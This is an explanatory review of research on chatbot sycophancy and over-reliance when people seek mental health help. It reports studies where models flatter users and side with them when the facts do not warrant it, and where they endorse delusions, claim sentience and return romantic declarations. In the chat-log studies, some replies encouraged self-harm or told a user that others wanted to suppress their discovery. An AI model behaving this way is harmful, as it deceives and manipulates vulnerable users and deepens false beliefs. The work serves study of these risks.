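# Sycophancy and over-reliance on instant availability when people seek mental health help from AI chatbots

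## Why people take distress to chatbots, and the two risks that follow

A chatbot is a program that converses in ordinary language. The best-known ones, including OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Their makers offer them as general assistants for writing, searching or programming, but people also talk to them about panic at night, quarrels with partners, low mood and thoughts of suicide. Psychologists call turning to any source, human or not, for relief from distress or advice about it help-seeking.

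People who take mental health concerns to a chatbot mostly use ChatGPT. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (Bernaerts, Buelens and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 Belgian students who had taken such concerns to a chatbot, and 70 named ChatGPT. Because ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot, good results for therapy chatbots, which are built and tested to deliver psychological treatment or structured self-help, do not apply to it.

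General-purpose chatbots tend to agree with the user, and they answer at any hour, as often as the user likes. When someone is in distress, agreement can strengthen a distorted belief, and instant answers can replace the waiting, thinking and company that usually help people get past a bad evening. Instant access also helps people, some of whom have nowhere else to turn.

### How common it is

The most reliable figures come from surveys of randomly recruited people. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, asked 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 whether they had sought mental health information or advice from an AI tool in the past year, and 16% had. The share was 28% among adults under 30 and 8% among those aged 50 and over. It was 30% among uninsured adults and 14% among insured ones. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that 10% of the 5,119 adults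 surveyed in February used chatbots for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) breaks this down by age, from 20% of adults under 30 to 2% of those aged 65 and over.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) is the best source on younger people. It reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, of whom 19.2% had ever asked a chatbot for advice when feeling sad, angry, nervous or stressed. Of that group, 42.8% did so at least monthly and 5.8% daily or almost daily, or about one in twelve and one in ninety of all young people. Nearly two-thirds of the group had told nobody they used a chatbot this way. The same team's earlier paper, *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents*, reported 13.1% from a survey in February and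 March 2025. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, which may explain part of the rise.

Other surveys report much higher numbers, mostly because they sampled different groups. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. If about half of all adults use generative AI, that is about a sixth of the public, which matches KFF's figure. Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, found that 35% of their 1,805 respondents used AI for mental health support at least once a week. But the respondents were all under 50 and came from a commercial online panel, and the team warns against treating them as nationally representative. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental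 Health* cites an online survey of 499 adults who reported a mental health condition, in which 48.7% used AI for mental health support.

Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports that 53.6% of adults in a George Mason University survey used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. It describes the December 2025 survey of 507 adults as nationally representative. Managing stress is broader than seeking mental health advice, but the threefold gap between this figure and those from KFF and Pew seems too large for wording alone to explain. The KFF and Pew figures are fairly close to each other and look like the better guide.

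The numbers are also small when researchers count conversations instead of people. Bernaerts and colleagues cite one analysis in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations, and another in which personal guidance made up roughly 6% of conversations with Claude. If someone asks a chatbot for a recipe every day and for comfort once a month, a survey would count them as a person who seeks comfort from chatbots, but only about one in thirty of their logged conversations would be about comfort.

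### What counts as sycophancy

In McBain and colleagues' survey, 91.7% of the young people who had asked chatbots for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. McBain and colleagues caution that this may reflect the models' flattery and agreement more than the quality of the advice. Satisfaction ratings cannot be used to separate the two. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it.

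Sycophancy covers several behaviours, which researchers have to measure in different ways. A model may agree with a false claim, for instance by confirming that it is always safe to stop an antidepressant overnight. Anyone with a medical reference can catch that error. A model may also endorse a person's conduct, for instance by telling a man who says he has been reading his girlfriend's messages that he was only protecting himself. Researchers can't look up whether he was right, so they need an outside standard, such as what other people think of the same behaviour.

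A model can also be sycophantic by accepting the framing of a question. Suppose a woman concludes from three unanswered calls that her sister has abandoned her, and asks a chatbot how to find closure. It gives her five sensible suggestions. Every sentence in the reply may be true, but the reply treats the abandonment as a fact. This kind of sycophancy is probably the hardest to spot in conversations about distress, because people usually ask for help with a situation as they see it and seldom ask whether they see it correctly. Plain flattery, such as telling users how perceptive or brave they are, does not necessarily endorse their beliefs, though it may make them more willing to accept whatever comes next.

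Warmth itself is not a fault. Therapists often validate feelings without validating the beliefs attached to them. If a man is certain that his colleagues are laughing at him, a therapist might say that it sounds exhausting to sit in that office all day. That would still be true if the colleagues were in fact laughing at a video, whereas "Your colleagues are cruel" would not. A rough test of warranted empathy is therefore whether the sympathetic sentence would still be true if the belief were wrong. The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) draws a similar contrast between clinicians, who learn when to support a patient and when to challenge them, and chatbots that validate and agree.

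Published counts of "validation" therefore need careful interpretation. In *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures*, Notsu, Ryan and colleagues (2026) gave 54 simulated messages about everyday troubles to three models in June 2026, and two clinically trained coders categorized the contents of the 162 replies. Of these replies, 89.5% contained some acknowledgement or validation, 67.3% contained an interpretation of the user's feelings, and 35.2% contained an invitation to explore or reflect. The 89.5% figure does not measure sycophancy, because the category includes ordinary empathy and the coders did not judge whether the belief behind each feeling was sound.

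The 35.2% figure is more informative. The models supplied an account of the user's feelings about twice as often as they asked for one. Claude Opus 4.7 invited reflection in about two-thirds of its replies and Gemini 2.5 Pro in fewer than a tenth, so the technology does not make this pattern inevitable. The test covered only mild-to-moderate difficulties and single replies, and language models wrote the users' messages, so it shows little about what happens an hour into a conversation with a real person.

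### How training can reward agreement

In *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) attribute sycophancy to models that put user satisfaction ahead of safety, health or accuracy. Developers can produce such a model through preference training, which adjusts it towards replies that people score highly.

In outline, developers have a model write two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. They use many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply a rater would pick. They then adjust the chatbot over many rounds so that its replies score higher with the reward model. They may also use users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

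In an invented example, a woman tells a chatbot late at night that a friend hasn't answered her text for six hours, that the friend is obviously finished with her, and that she wants to end the friendship first. The chatbot could reply, "I'm so sorry. You deserve people who show up for you. Six hours of silence tells you where you stand, and walking away first is a way of respecting yourself." Or it could reply, "Six hours is a long time when you're already worried. But I can't tell from a late reply what she thinks of you. Has she gone quiet before? You might wait until tomorrow before sending something you can't take back."

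A rater with half a minute to spare might give the agreeing reply 8 out of 10 and the questioning reply 6. The questioning reply is better help, but it is less pleasant to read and leaves the user with the doubt she wanted to be rid of.

This matters even when raters are not unanimous. Suppose 65% of raters prefer the agreeing reply. A common kind of reward model gives each reply a score, r, and calculates the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A 65% preference then corresponds to a score gap of about 0.62. Developers commonly then train the chatbot to raise its score, with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from its earlier behaviour. The optimum under that rule multiplies the chatbot's earlier odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If the two replies started out equally likely and β is 0.2, the odds in favour of the agreeing reply become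 about 22 to 1, which means the chatbot would choose it over the other reply about 96% of the time.

The rater also scores the reply minutes after it appears. Whether the friendship lasted the week never enters the calculation.

Developers can counter sycophancy by telling raters to mark down unwarranted agreement, or by testing for it before release. These checks can fail, as OpenAI found when it withdrew an overly agreeable ChatGPT update in April 2025. The American Psychological Association's advisory describes many models as engineered for maximum engagement. That may be true of some products, but preference training can produce agreement unintentionally, so sycophancy alone is weak evidence that a developer was trying to maximize engagement.

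### What immediacy consists of

The most common reason people give for turning to chatbots is speed, not agreement. Among adults who had used AI for health information, 65% told KFF that wanting quick or immediate information or support was a major reason. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, and 29% said it was that they could not afford one. KFF asked about physical and mental health together, so the figures for mental health alone could differ. Bernaerts and colleagues asked a small student sample about mental health support alone, and 63% chose constant availability, 47% found a chatbot easier to talk to than a person, 33% valued anonymity and 19% mentioned cost.

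Immediacy means that people can use a chatbot at any moment, without delay, cost or a limit on how often they ask. Other sources of help have some of these features.

| Source of help | Wait | Cost | Fatigue | Limit on repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend | Until the friend is awake and free | No money, but a favour to return | Gets tired, and shows it | May object to the same question a fifth time |
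| A helpline | Often minutes, longer at busy times | Usually nothing | Staff work in shifts | The call ends, and some lines set limits for frequent callers |
| Weekly therapy | Up to a week, often longer for a first appointment | A fee, unless insurance or a public service pays | The therapist has other patients and goes home | About an hour, and the therapist may raise the repetition as a topic |
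| A general-purpose chatbot | Seconds | Nothing for the basic version | None | Little beyond message caps on free plans |

A helpline already offers free help in the middle of the night, but a chatbot can also answer the same question repeatedly without tiring or objecting. The limits of human listeners come mostly from biology and staffing and weren't designed as treatment, but they can still be informative. When a friend sighs at the fourth version of a question, the asker learns something about the question. These limits also shut people out. For an uninsured adult with no regular doctor, a free answer in seconds may be the only help available that night.

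Most people use this access only occasionally. Among the Belgian students, 68.5% rarely talked to a chatbot about their mental health, and none did so daily. Ueda and colleagues classed 5.5% of their sample as heavy users. Using chatbots for support also doesn't imply confidence in them. Adults under 30 turn to chatbots for emotional support more often than any other age group, but in a June 2026 survey, 49% of them thought chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, and only 23% thought the reverse (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

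### How relief builds a habit

People tend to repeat an act that removes something unpleasant. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement, where "negative" refers to the removal. For example, if a tablet relieves someone's headache, they take one a little sooner the next time.

Worry can work the same way. A healthy student feels her heart skip a beat and fears a heart attack. She asks a chatbot, which correctly tells her that an occasional skipped beat is usually harmless, and her fear drops within a minute. The next evening she asks about a smaller flutter, and by the end of the week she asks before she fully notices that she is afraid. Relief tends to reinforce a behavior more strongly when it comes quickly, and few other sources of comfort are as quick as a chatbot.

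The answers she got were true and each was reasonable on its own, so they weren't sycophantic. Clinicians call her repeated asking "reassurance seeking". If it also keeps her from learning that the fear would have faded without an answer, it is a safety behaviour, an act that lowers anxiety immediately but keeps the fear going in the long run. Mitch Prinstein, science adviser to the American Psychological Association, had something close to this in mind when he spoke of therapy's "gentle friction" in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*.

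Most habits that people keep because they bring relief are harmless, and asking a chatbot about a worry once before going to sleep does no harm. Asking becomes a problem when the worry returns sooner each time, or when it leaves less room for sleep, friends or treatment. Displacement is chatbot use that replaces human contact, professional care or a person's own ways of coping.

### Two pathways to harm

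A chatbot's agreement can strengthen a user's belief. The user states an interpretation, the chatbot affirms it, and the user treats the reply as a second opinion, although it mostly repeats their own view. The user then states the belief more confidently, and the chatbot's next reply builds on that stronger version because the conversation so far shapes its response. According to Diel and colleagues, Dohnány and colleagues call this loop bidirectional belief amplification.

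The other risk is that instant relief changes how a person copes. They ask a question when distressed, the answer brings relief, and the relief leads them to ask again sooner. Over weeks they get less practice at waiting, at reflective engagement (examining an interpretation and its alternatives before accepting an answer or acting) and at calling someone.

The two risks need different evidence and different fixes. To test whether agreement changes beliefs, researchers can give people agreeing and non-agreeing replies to the same problem and measure their confidence before and after. To test whether coping changes, they have to follow people for longer and record what they do when they are distressed. A more honest chatbot would not have helped the student with the skipped heartbeat, and a chatbot with a daily time limit could still agree with people when it shouldn't.

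In practice the two pathways can reinforce each other. The woman with the unanswered text gets agreement at midnight, and because the reply takes her side completely, she feels better than a careful answer would have made her feel. That makes her more likely to ask again at one o'clock, about an old slight she has just remembered. She can get ten rounds of agreement without asking her friend, who is asleep and didn't reply because their phone was flat.

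No one knows how often this happens. Diel and colleagues screened 3,137 articles and kept 119 on the mental health harms of chatbots. Of these, 32 were general conceptual pieces without data. Another 29 dealt with use for mental health support, and 18 of those scored chatbot replies to written scenarios, which cannot show how a reply affects a person. Thirty-six covered dependence, more than half of which measured use and symptoms only once, and seven covered delusions, six of them conceptual. The strongest evidence, including a few experiments, concerned a different problem, the loss of mental skills when people hand over tasks such as essay writing. The reviewers found much discussion of sycophancy but no research on its effect on users' symptoms. They deliberately left out benefits and did not grade the quality of the studies, so the review cannot show whether chatbots do more harm than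 good.

Surveys that find heavy chatbot users in a worse state also cannot show whether the chatbots caused it, because distress may lead people to use chatbots more. In Ueda and colleagues' sample, respondents with suicidal thoughts had 2.4 times the odds of being heavy users. Diel and colleagues describe a study that followed 3,843 adolescents across two time points, in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. This is only one study, but it is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that chatbots make people ill. Experiments that vary how a chatbot replies, or who gets to use one, can separate cause from effect.

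## Agreeable advice about personal conflicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults on ordinary quarrels between partners, relatives and friends. Few such quarrels would lead anyone to see a therapist, but people in distress often talk about quarrels, and a chatbot gets only the user's account. The team also measured how often answers from 11 widely used models favor the user's side.

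### How often models side with the user

The models answered 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were requests for personal advice that people had already answered on Reddit or in advice columns. Another 2,000 were posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The team used only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 were short statements about a possibly harmful act, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

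GPT-4o labeled each reply to the advice requests and the harmful acts as openly endorsing what the user had done, openly disapproving of it, or neither. The endorsement rate is the number of endorsing replies divided by the total number of endorsing and disapproving replies.

On the advice requests, people had an endorsement rate of 39%, while the models averaged about 87%, a gap of 48 percentage points. The models judged the writer not at fault in 51% of the forum disputes. Their endorsement rate for the harmful acts was 47%, with no human answers for comparison. The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is easy to misread as a relative increase, but it is a gap in percentage points. On the advice requests, the models' rate was more than double the human rate.

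The rate excludes most replies, which took neither side. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported the full counts in the preprint of the same paper. Across all the models' replies to the advice requests, 25% openly endorsed the user and 3% openly disapproved, compared with 12% and 19% of the human answers. The models endorsed users about twice as often as people did, but the larger difference was that they almost never criticized them. When the replies that took neither side are included, two of the smaller models endorsed users no more often than people did.

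The rates for the harmful acts also varied widely between models, from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek, with Claude at 29% and GPT-4o at 67%. The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and developers have since released newer models, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

The 39% yardstick is also debatable. In a letter to Science, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, where people flatter each other too (reported in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). A sister might say "of course you were right" and change the subject, whereas a stranger on Reddit has no obligation to the writer. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* that no single human baseline fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral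 outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute because users often see chatbots as neutral. That defence seems fair, but it doesn't settle whether a chatbot is more indulgent than the friend it might replace.

### What one conversation changed

In two of the experiments, people imagined that they had written one of four forum posts about a dispute, then read a single reply. The agreeing reply was GPT-4o's defence of the writer, whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong in all four cases. The disapproving reply argued for the forum's verdict in the same style. One experiment, with 804 people, also varied the tone. Some participants read a cool, machine-like version and others read a chatty one that opened with "Hey there". The other experiment, with 801 people, used only the cool version but told some participants that a person had written it.

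The live-chat experiment was closer to real use. Its 800 participants each recalled a quarrel they had had and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both versions had to stay polite and empathic, and neither could suggest an apology or any other step unless the user asked about it. When the team gave the same conversations to ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users about as often as the agreeing version did.

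The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after agreement than after disapproval. Every scale runs up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
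| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chat, people rated themselves about 5.2 out of 7 on being in the right when the chatbot agreed with them and about 4.2 when it disapproved. Their willingness to repair the conflict by apologizing, making things better and changing their own behaviour averaged about 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after disapproval. The average participant still leaned slightly towards making amends after eight rounds with a chatbot that took their side. Judging by the published confidence intervals, Cohen's d was about 0.6 for feeling in the right and 0.26 for willingness to repair.

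The effects were larger for imagined disputes, perhaps because participants knew only one paragraph about them. Someone who remembers a real dispute has more information to weigh against a chatbot's opinion.

Participants who imagined a dispute also wrote a message to the other person involved. In an exploratory analysis, 75% of those who had read a disapproving response apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one. Writing an apology is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, though participants didn't have to send their messages.

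When replies took the same side, whether they were chatty or stiff made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. This supports treating warmth and agreement as separate things. People trusted the same text less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but agreement influenced them just as much.

Participants rated the agreeing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. A developer who used these ratings for preference training would therefore have rewarded the replies that left participants less willing to apologize.

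People also seem to have trouble recognizing agreement as bias. In the live chat, 7% of participants who talked to the agreeing model described it, unprompted, as objective or fair, as did 8% of those who talked to the disapproving one. This is a weak test because it counts only people who thought to mention it. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports a stronger result, that people saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Wording may be part of the reason, since the models in Cheng's work rarely told users outright that they were right (Stanford University, 2026). One user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model replied that these actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire to understand" the relationship.

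In the experiment that varied the stated source, agreement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. This is worrying because people who want an outside opinion on a quarrel are likely to choose an adviser they consider objective.

### One dispute, two replies

In one of the imagined disputes, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant. The writer quietly tells their parents at Christmas, in the brother's home. The parents try to hide their delight because the brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. The siblings grow suspicious when the writer's wife doesn't drink, so the writer tells them too and asks them to keep quiet, "because we don't want people to know yet". The brother tells his wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas. The writer says they only wanted to share their joy, and asks whether they were in the wrong.

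The agreeing reply says they were not. It calls the wish to share the news natural and praises the writer for having been "considerate of your sister-in-law's recent loss". Nothing in the account supports that praise. The writer asked for silence because the couple weren't ready for people to know, while the parents held back for the sister-in-law's sake. The reply also says the writer acted "as cautiously as possible", which overlooks the obvious alternative of phoning the parents a few days later.

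The writer came with a doubt, and the reply gave them a more flattering account than their own. If they repeat that account to the brother or the chatbot, they may well begin with how careful they were to protect the sister-in-law, and the next listener will respond to that version. The more flattering account is in the text of the reply, but what happens afterward is conjecture, because participants read only one reply to this dispute.

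The disapproving reply points out that the announcement came three weeks after a miscarriage, in the grieving woman's own home, and could have waited, all of which the agreeing reply leaves out. But it also goes beyond the account by suggesting that this sort of insensitivity is probably why the sister-in-law isn't close to the writer's family. The account says only that she isn't close to her own family. Each participant given this dispute therefore read either a flattering distortion or a scolding one, neither of which a good adviser would write.

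Cheng and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's agreement may make people less willing to make amends by keeping their attention on themselves. They had GPT-4o label whether each chatbot reply in the live chats mentioned another person and whether it considered that person's point of view. The agreeing model mentioned another person less often than the disapproving model did. It also considered that person's point of view much less often, in fewer than 10% of its replies.

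This explanation is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory and the experiment did not isolate the cause. It is hard to tell someone that they behaved badly without mentioning the person they hurt, whereas a reply can say "that makes sense" without mentioning anyone else. To test the explanation, researchers would need replies that agree with the writer and also discuss the other person. The reply about the pregnancy did both. It called the sister-in-law's distress understandable but still said the writer was not at fault.

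### Agreement compared with neutrality

The three experiments compared agreement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as implicit agreement. Participants also rated themselves only after reading or chatting. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that agreement made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both.

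Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose co-authors include Cheng and Lee, did use a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*. In a three-week study, people assigned an agreeable chatbot ended up less satisfied with their social interactions than people assigned a neutral one. One possible reason was that the agreeable chatbot had made them think less of the people they discussed. The team filed a plan in advance to test this, then ran a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to the agreeable model did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to the neutral one, and they were no worse at considering that person's perspective.

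The studies' different comparisons probably explain much of their apparent disagreement. In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, agreeable chatbots made people more certain of their attitudes and disagreeable ones made them less certain, so comparing the two combines both effects. The three-week study is consistent with this explanation. Its participants felt more certain after talking to an agreeable chatbot than after talking to a challenging one, but not detectably more certain than after talking to a neutral one.

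But agreement does seem to have some effect of its own. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with an agreeable or a neutral model. Those who used the agreeable model said it gave them more confidence and clarity about what to do next (Cohen's d = 0.39).

The teams also measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people how right they had been and whether they would make amends, while the follow-up asked about blame and perspective-taking. A person can feel entirely justified without blaming anyone else. The agreeing reply about the pregnancy encourages this reaction by telling the writer that they did nothing wrong and that the sister-in-law's tears were natural. A questionnaire about blame might show no change after such a reply, even if the writer no longer considered apologizing.

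If the 1,099 people were split evenly between two conditions, the follow-up had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as d = 0.17, smaller than the effect on repair in Cheng's live chat. But the paper reports the result in a footnote without effect sizes, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

Settling the matter would require comparing agreeing, neutral and disapproving replies in one experiment, asking both sets of questions, and taking ratings before and after. For now, the evidence supports a narrower claim than people usually take from Cheng's paper. A chatbot that sides with users leaves them surer of themselves, and less ready to make amends, than one that opposes them. Cheng and colleagues also suggest that uncritical agreement may leave people worse off than getting no advice. That may be true, but they had no group that went without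 advice.

### What carries over to people in distress

Cheng and colleagues did not recruit patients. For the live chat, they chose minor, ambiguous quarrels, such as leaving a sibling off a party list or going to an ex's art show without telling a partner. They did this partly to avoid upsetting anyone and partly because people can change their minds about such cases. The effect may be larger or smaller for someone in a crisis or with a fixed delusional belief. Participants also answered within minutes of the conversation, and the researchers did not check whether any of them later apologized.

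Making amends is not always the healthy outcome. Outside judges had found the writer at fault in the imagined disputes, so an apology was arguably due. But nobody had judged who was right in the live chat disputes, and some participants may have deserved the support they got. The live chat experiment measured the effect of agreement whether or not the facts warranted it, so its results don't isolate the effect of sycophancy, which is unwarranted agreement.

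This matters more in clinical settings. A depressed woman who apologizes for everything, or a man whose partner frightens him, might be better off apologizing less. The results are also not a reason to use the disapproving model instead, since telling a person with severe guilt that their conduct was morally unacceptable could harm them.

The results on trust seem more likely to carry over to people in distress, who also rate the replies they get and decide whether to come back. Nothing in the experiments suggests that they would be better at spotting one-sided support. In the live chat, the effects did not depend reliably on age, personality or attitudes to AI. But the team did not compare people with and without psychological symptoms, so distress could make the effects stronger or weaker.

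Real conversations also build on earlier ones, whereas the live chat lasted eight rounds and started with no information about the user. *Extended AI Interactions Shape Sycophancy and Perspective Mimesis* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of people's interactions with a chatbot to test the effect of such a history, and found that it often made models more sycophantic. Someone who has complained about the same partner for a month may therefore get more agreement than a new user who describes the same quarrel.

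## Delusional beliefs in long conversations

Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat experiment talked to a chatbot for eight rounds. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied people whose conversations often ran to hundreds or thousands of messages. These people came to believe, for example, that they had invented faster-than-light travel.

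In psychiatry, a delusion is a false belief that a person keeps despite clear evidence against it. Delusions are a common symptom of psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality and may also hear voices or speak incoherently. A delusional spiral is a long conversation in which a user becomes more confident in a false belief as the chatbot keeps confirming it.

### Nineteen sets of chat records

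Moore and colleagues obtained the chat records of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. Some answered the team's survey, which ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people with such experiences. The records contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the longest had 5,067. Of the messages for which the model is known, 81% came from chats with GPT-4o and 12% from chats with GPT-5.

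One user began by asking about physics and accepted a mistaken explanation from the chatbot. The user then came to believe they had found a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another user, who was writing a screenplay, had the chatbot play a recurring character and fell in love with it after it wrote love letters.

The researchers defined 28 features to look for, which they call codes. Some apply to users' messages, such as endorsing a delusion, and others to the chatbot's, such as claiming to have feelings. Gemini 3 Flash then scored every message for each relevant code, using the three preceding messages as context.

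To check the scores, three people independently judged each of 560 messages. Kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61 among the human raters and 0.57 between Gemini and the human majority, which is moderate to fairly good. Gemini matched the majority on 78% of the messages. It seldom missed a feature that people saw, but the majority confirmed only 183 of the 299 features it flagged.

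Its accuracy also varied a lot between codes, as the table shows. The shares are averages across the 19 users, and the last column comes from a check of just 20 messages per code.

| Feature | Share of that speaker's messages | Flagged messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot gives the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
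| Chatbot restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

The figure for sentience looks reliable, but the one for grand significance is probably much too high. The human raters hardly agreed with each other about that code either.

Moore and colleagues grouped six codes as sycophancy and found at least one of them in most of the chatbots' messages, giving the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. Neither figure measures unwarranted agreement, because the group includes restating a user's point and encouraging the user. The 29.4% rate for endorsed delusions is a closer measure. It is nearly twice the users' own rate, though chatbots may simply write longer messages, which have more room for a delusional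 sentence.

Users and chatbots also expressed attachment to each other. Fifteen of the 19 users sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest. After such a message, the chatbot's odds of expressing romantic interest within the next three messages were 7.4 times the usual, and its odds of claiming sentience were 3.9 times the usual.

When either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as it was after other messages. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. The analysis can't show that such messages keep people talking, because it compares messages at the same relative position, such as halfway through, and a long conversation has more messages left at that point than a short one. If declarations of love usually take a few hundred messages to arise, they will appear mainly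 in conversations that were long for some other reason.

Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, all of which two researchers checked by hand. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide.

### What a sample chosen for harm cannot show

The team looked for people who had come to harm and left out records that showed no sign of delusions, so every user in the sample had delusions. The study therefore cannot be used to estimate how often chatbot users become delusional.

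The lack of a comparison group matters more. If chatbots affirm nearly everyone, frequent affirmation can't explain why these 19 people spiraled and others didn't. Affirmation may well be common in ordinary conversations too, since Notsu and colleagues found acknowledgement or validation in most replies to everyday troubles. A better test would apply the same codes to the records of people who used the same models as heavily and came to no harm.

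Three users account for 57% of the messages. Averaging across users keeps them from dominating the main percentages, but 19 people is still a small sample. The team also had no diagnoses or medical outcomes, so it couldn't tell who was already ill when the conversations began.

The records do show what the chatbots wrote, without relying on anyone's memory. One user brought articles and the opinions of acquaintances as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. This was a bad reply regardless of the user's state of mind beforehand.

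### How two sides could amplify a belief

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that such conversations develop as the chatbot and the user adapt to each other. *Folie à deux* is psychiatry's term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Each reply supports the user's suspicion, and the user then states it more firmly. Users also contribute to this loop because people generally give extra weight to information that fits what they already think.

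Dohnány and colleagues expect some people to be more susceptible than others. People with psychosis tend to reach confident conclusions from little evidence. Isolated people have fewer others to discuss an idea with and may spend more time with a chatbot.

The team illustrated the loop with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user and another played the chatbot. Each began with the user saying that colleagues had gone to lunch without them and asking whether this was deliberate. A third copy rated how paranoid each message was from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from either side predicted more paranoid replies from the other, even after the team allowed for how paranoid the speaker had already been.

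This is weak evidence about people because no people took part. The team also told the chatbot which of six personas to adopt, from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions, so some of the amplification came from the instructions. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative and say they don't know how common the loop is.

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the loop in the records of the same 19 users. Their statistical model uses what both sides have already written to predict whether the next message will endorse a delusion, with each message's influence fading over time. When they removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, its predictions got worse by far more than chance would explain.

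A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect faded within a turn or two. The chatbot's effect on the user started at about a fifth of that strength and lasted longer. The chatbot's earlier messages had the largest effect overall, on average roughly tripling the odds that it would endorse a delusion in later ones. They raised the user's odds of endorsing one by a little under half.

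If that is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that has praised a theory for two hundred messages may keep praising it after the user begins to doubt it. Starting a new conversation should help, unless the product carries over memories from earlier chats. One of the 19 users avoided a fresh start by asking the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasting that message into a series of new conversations.

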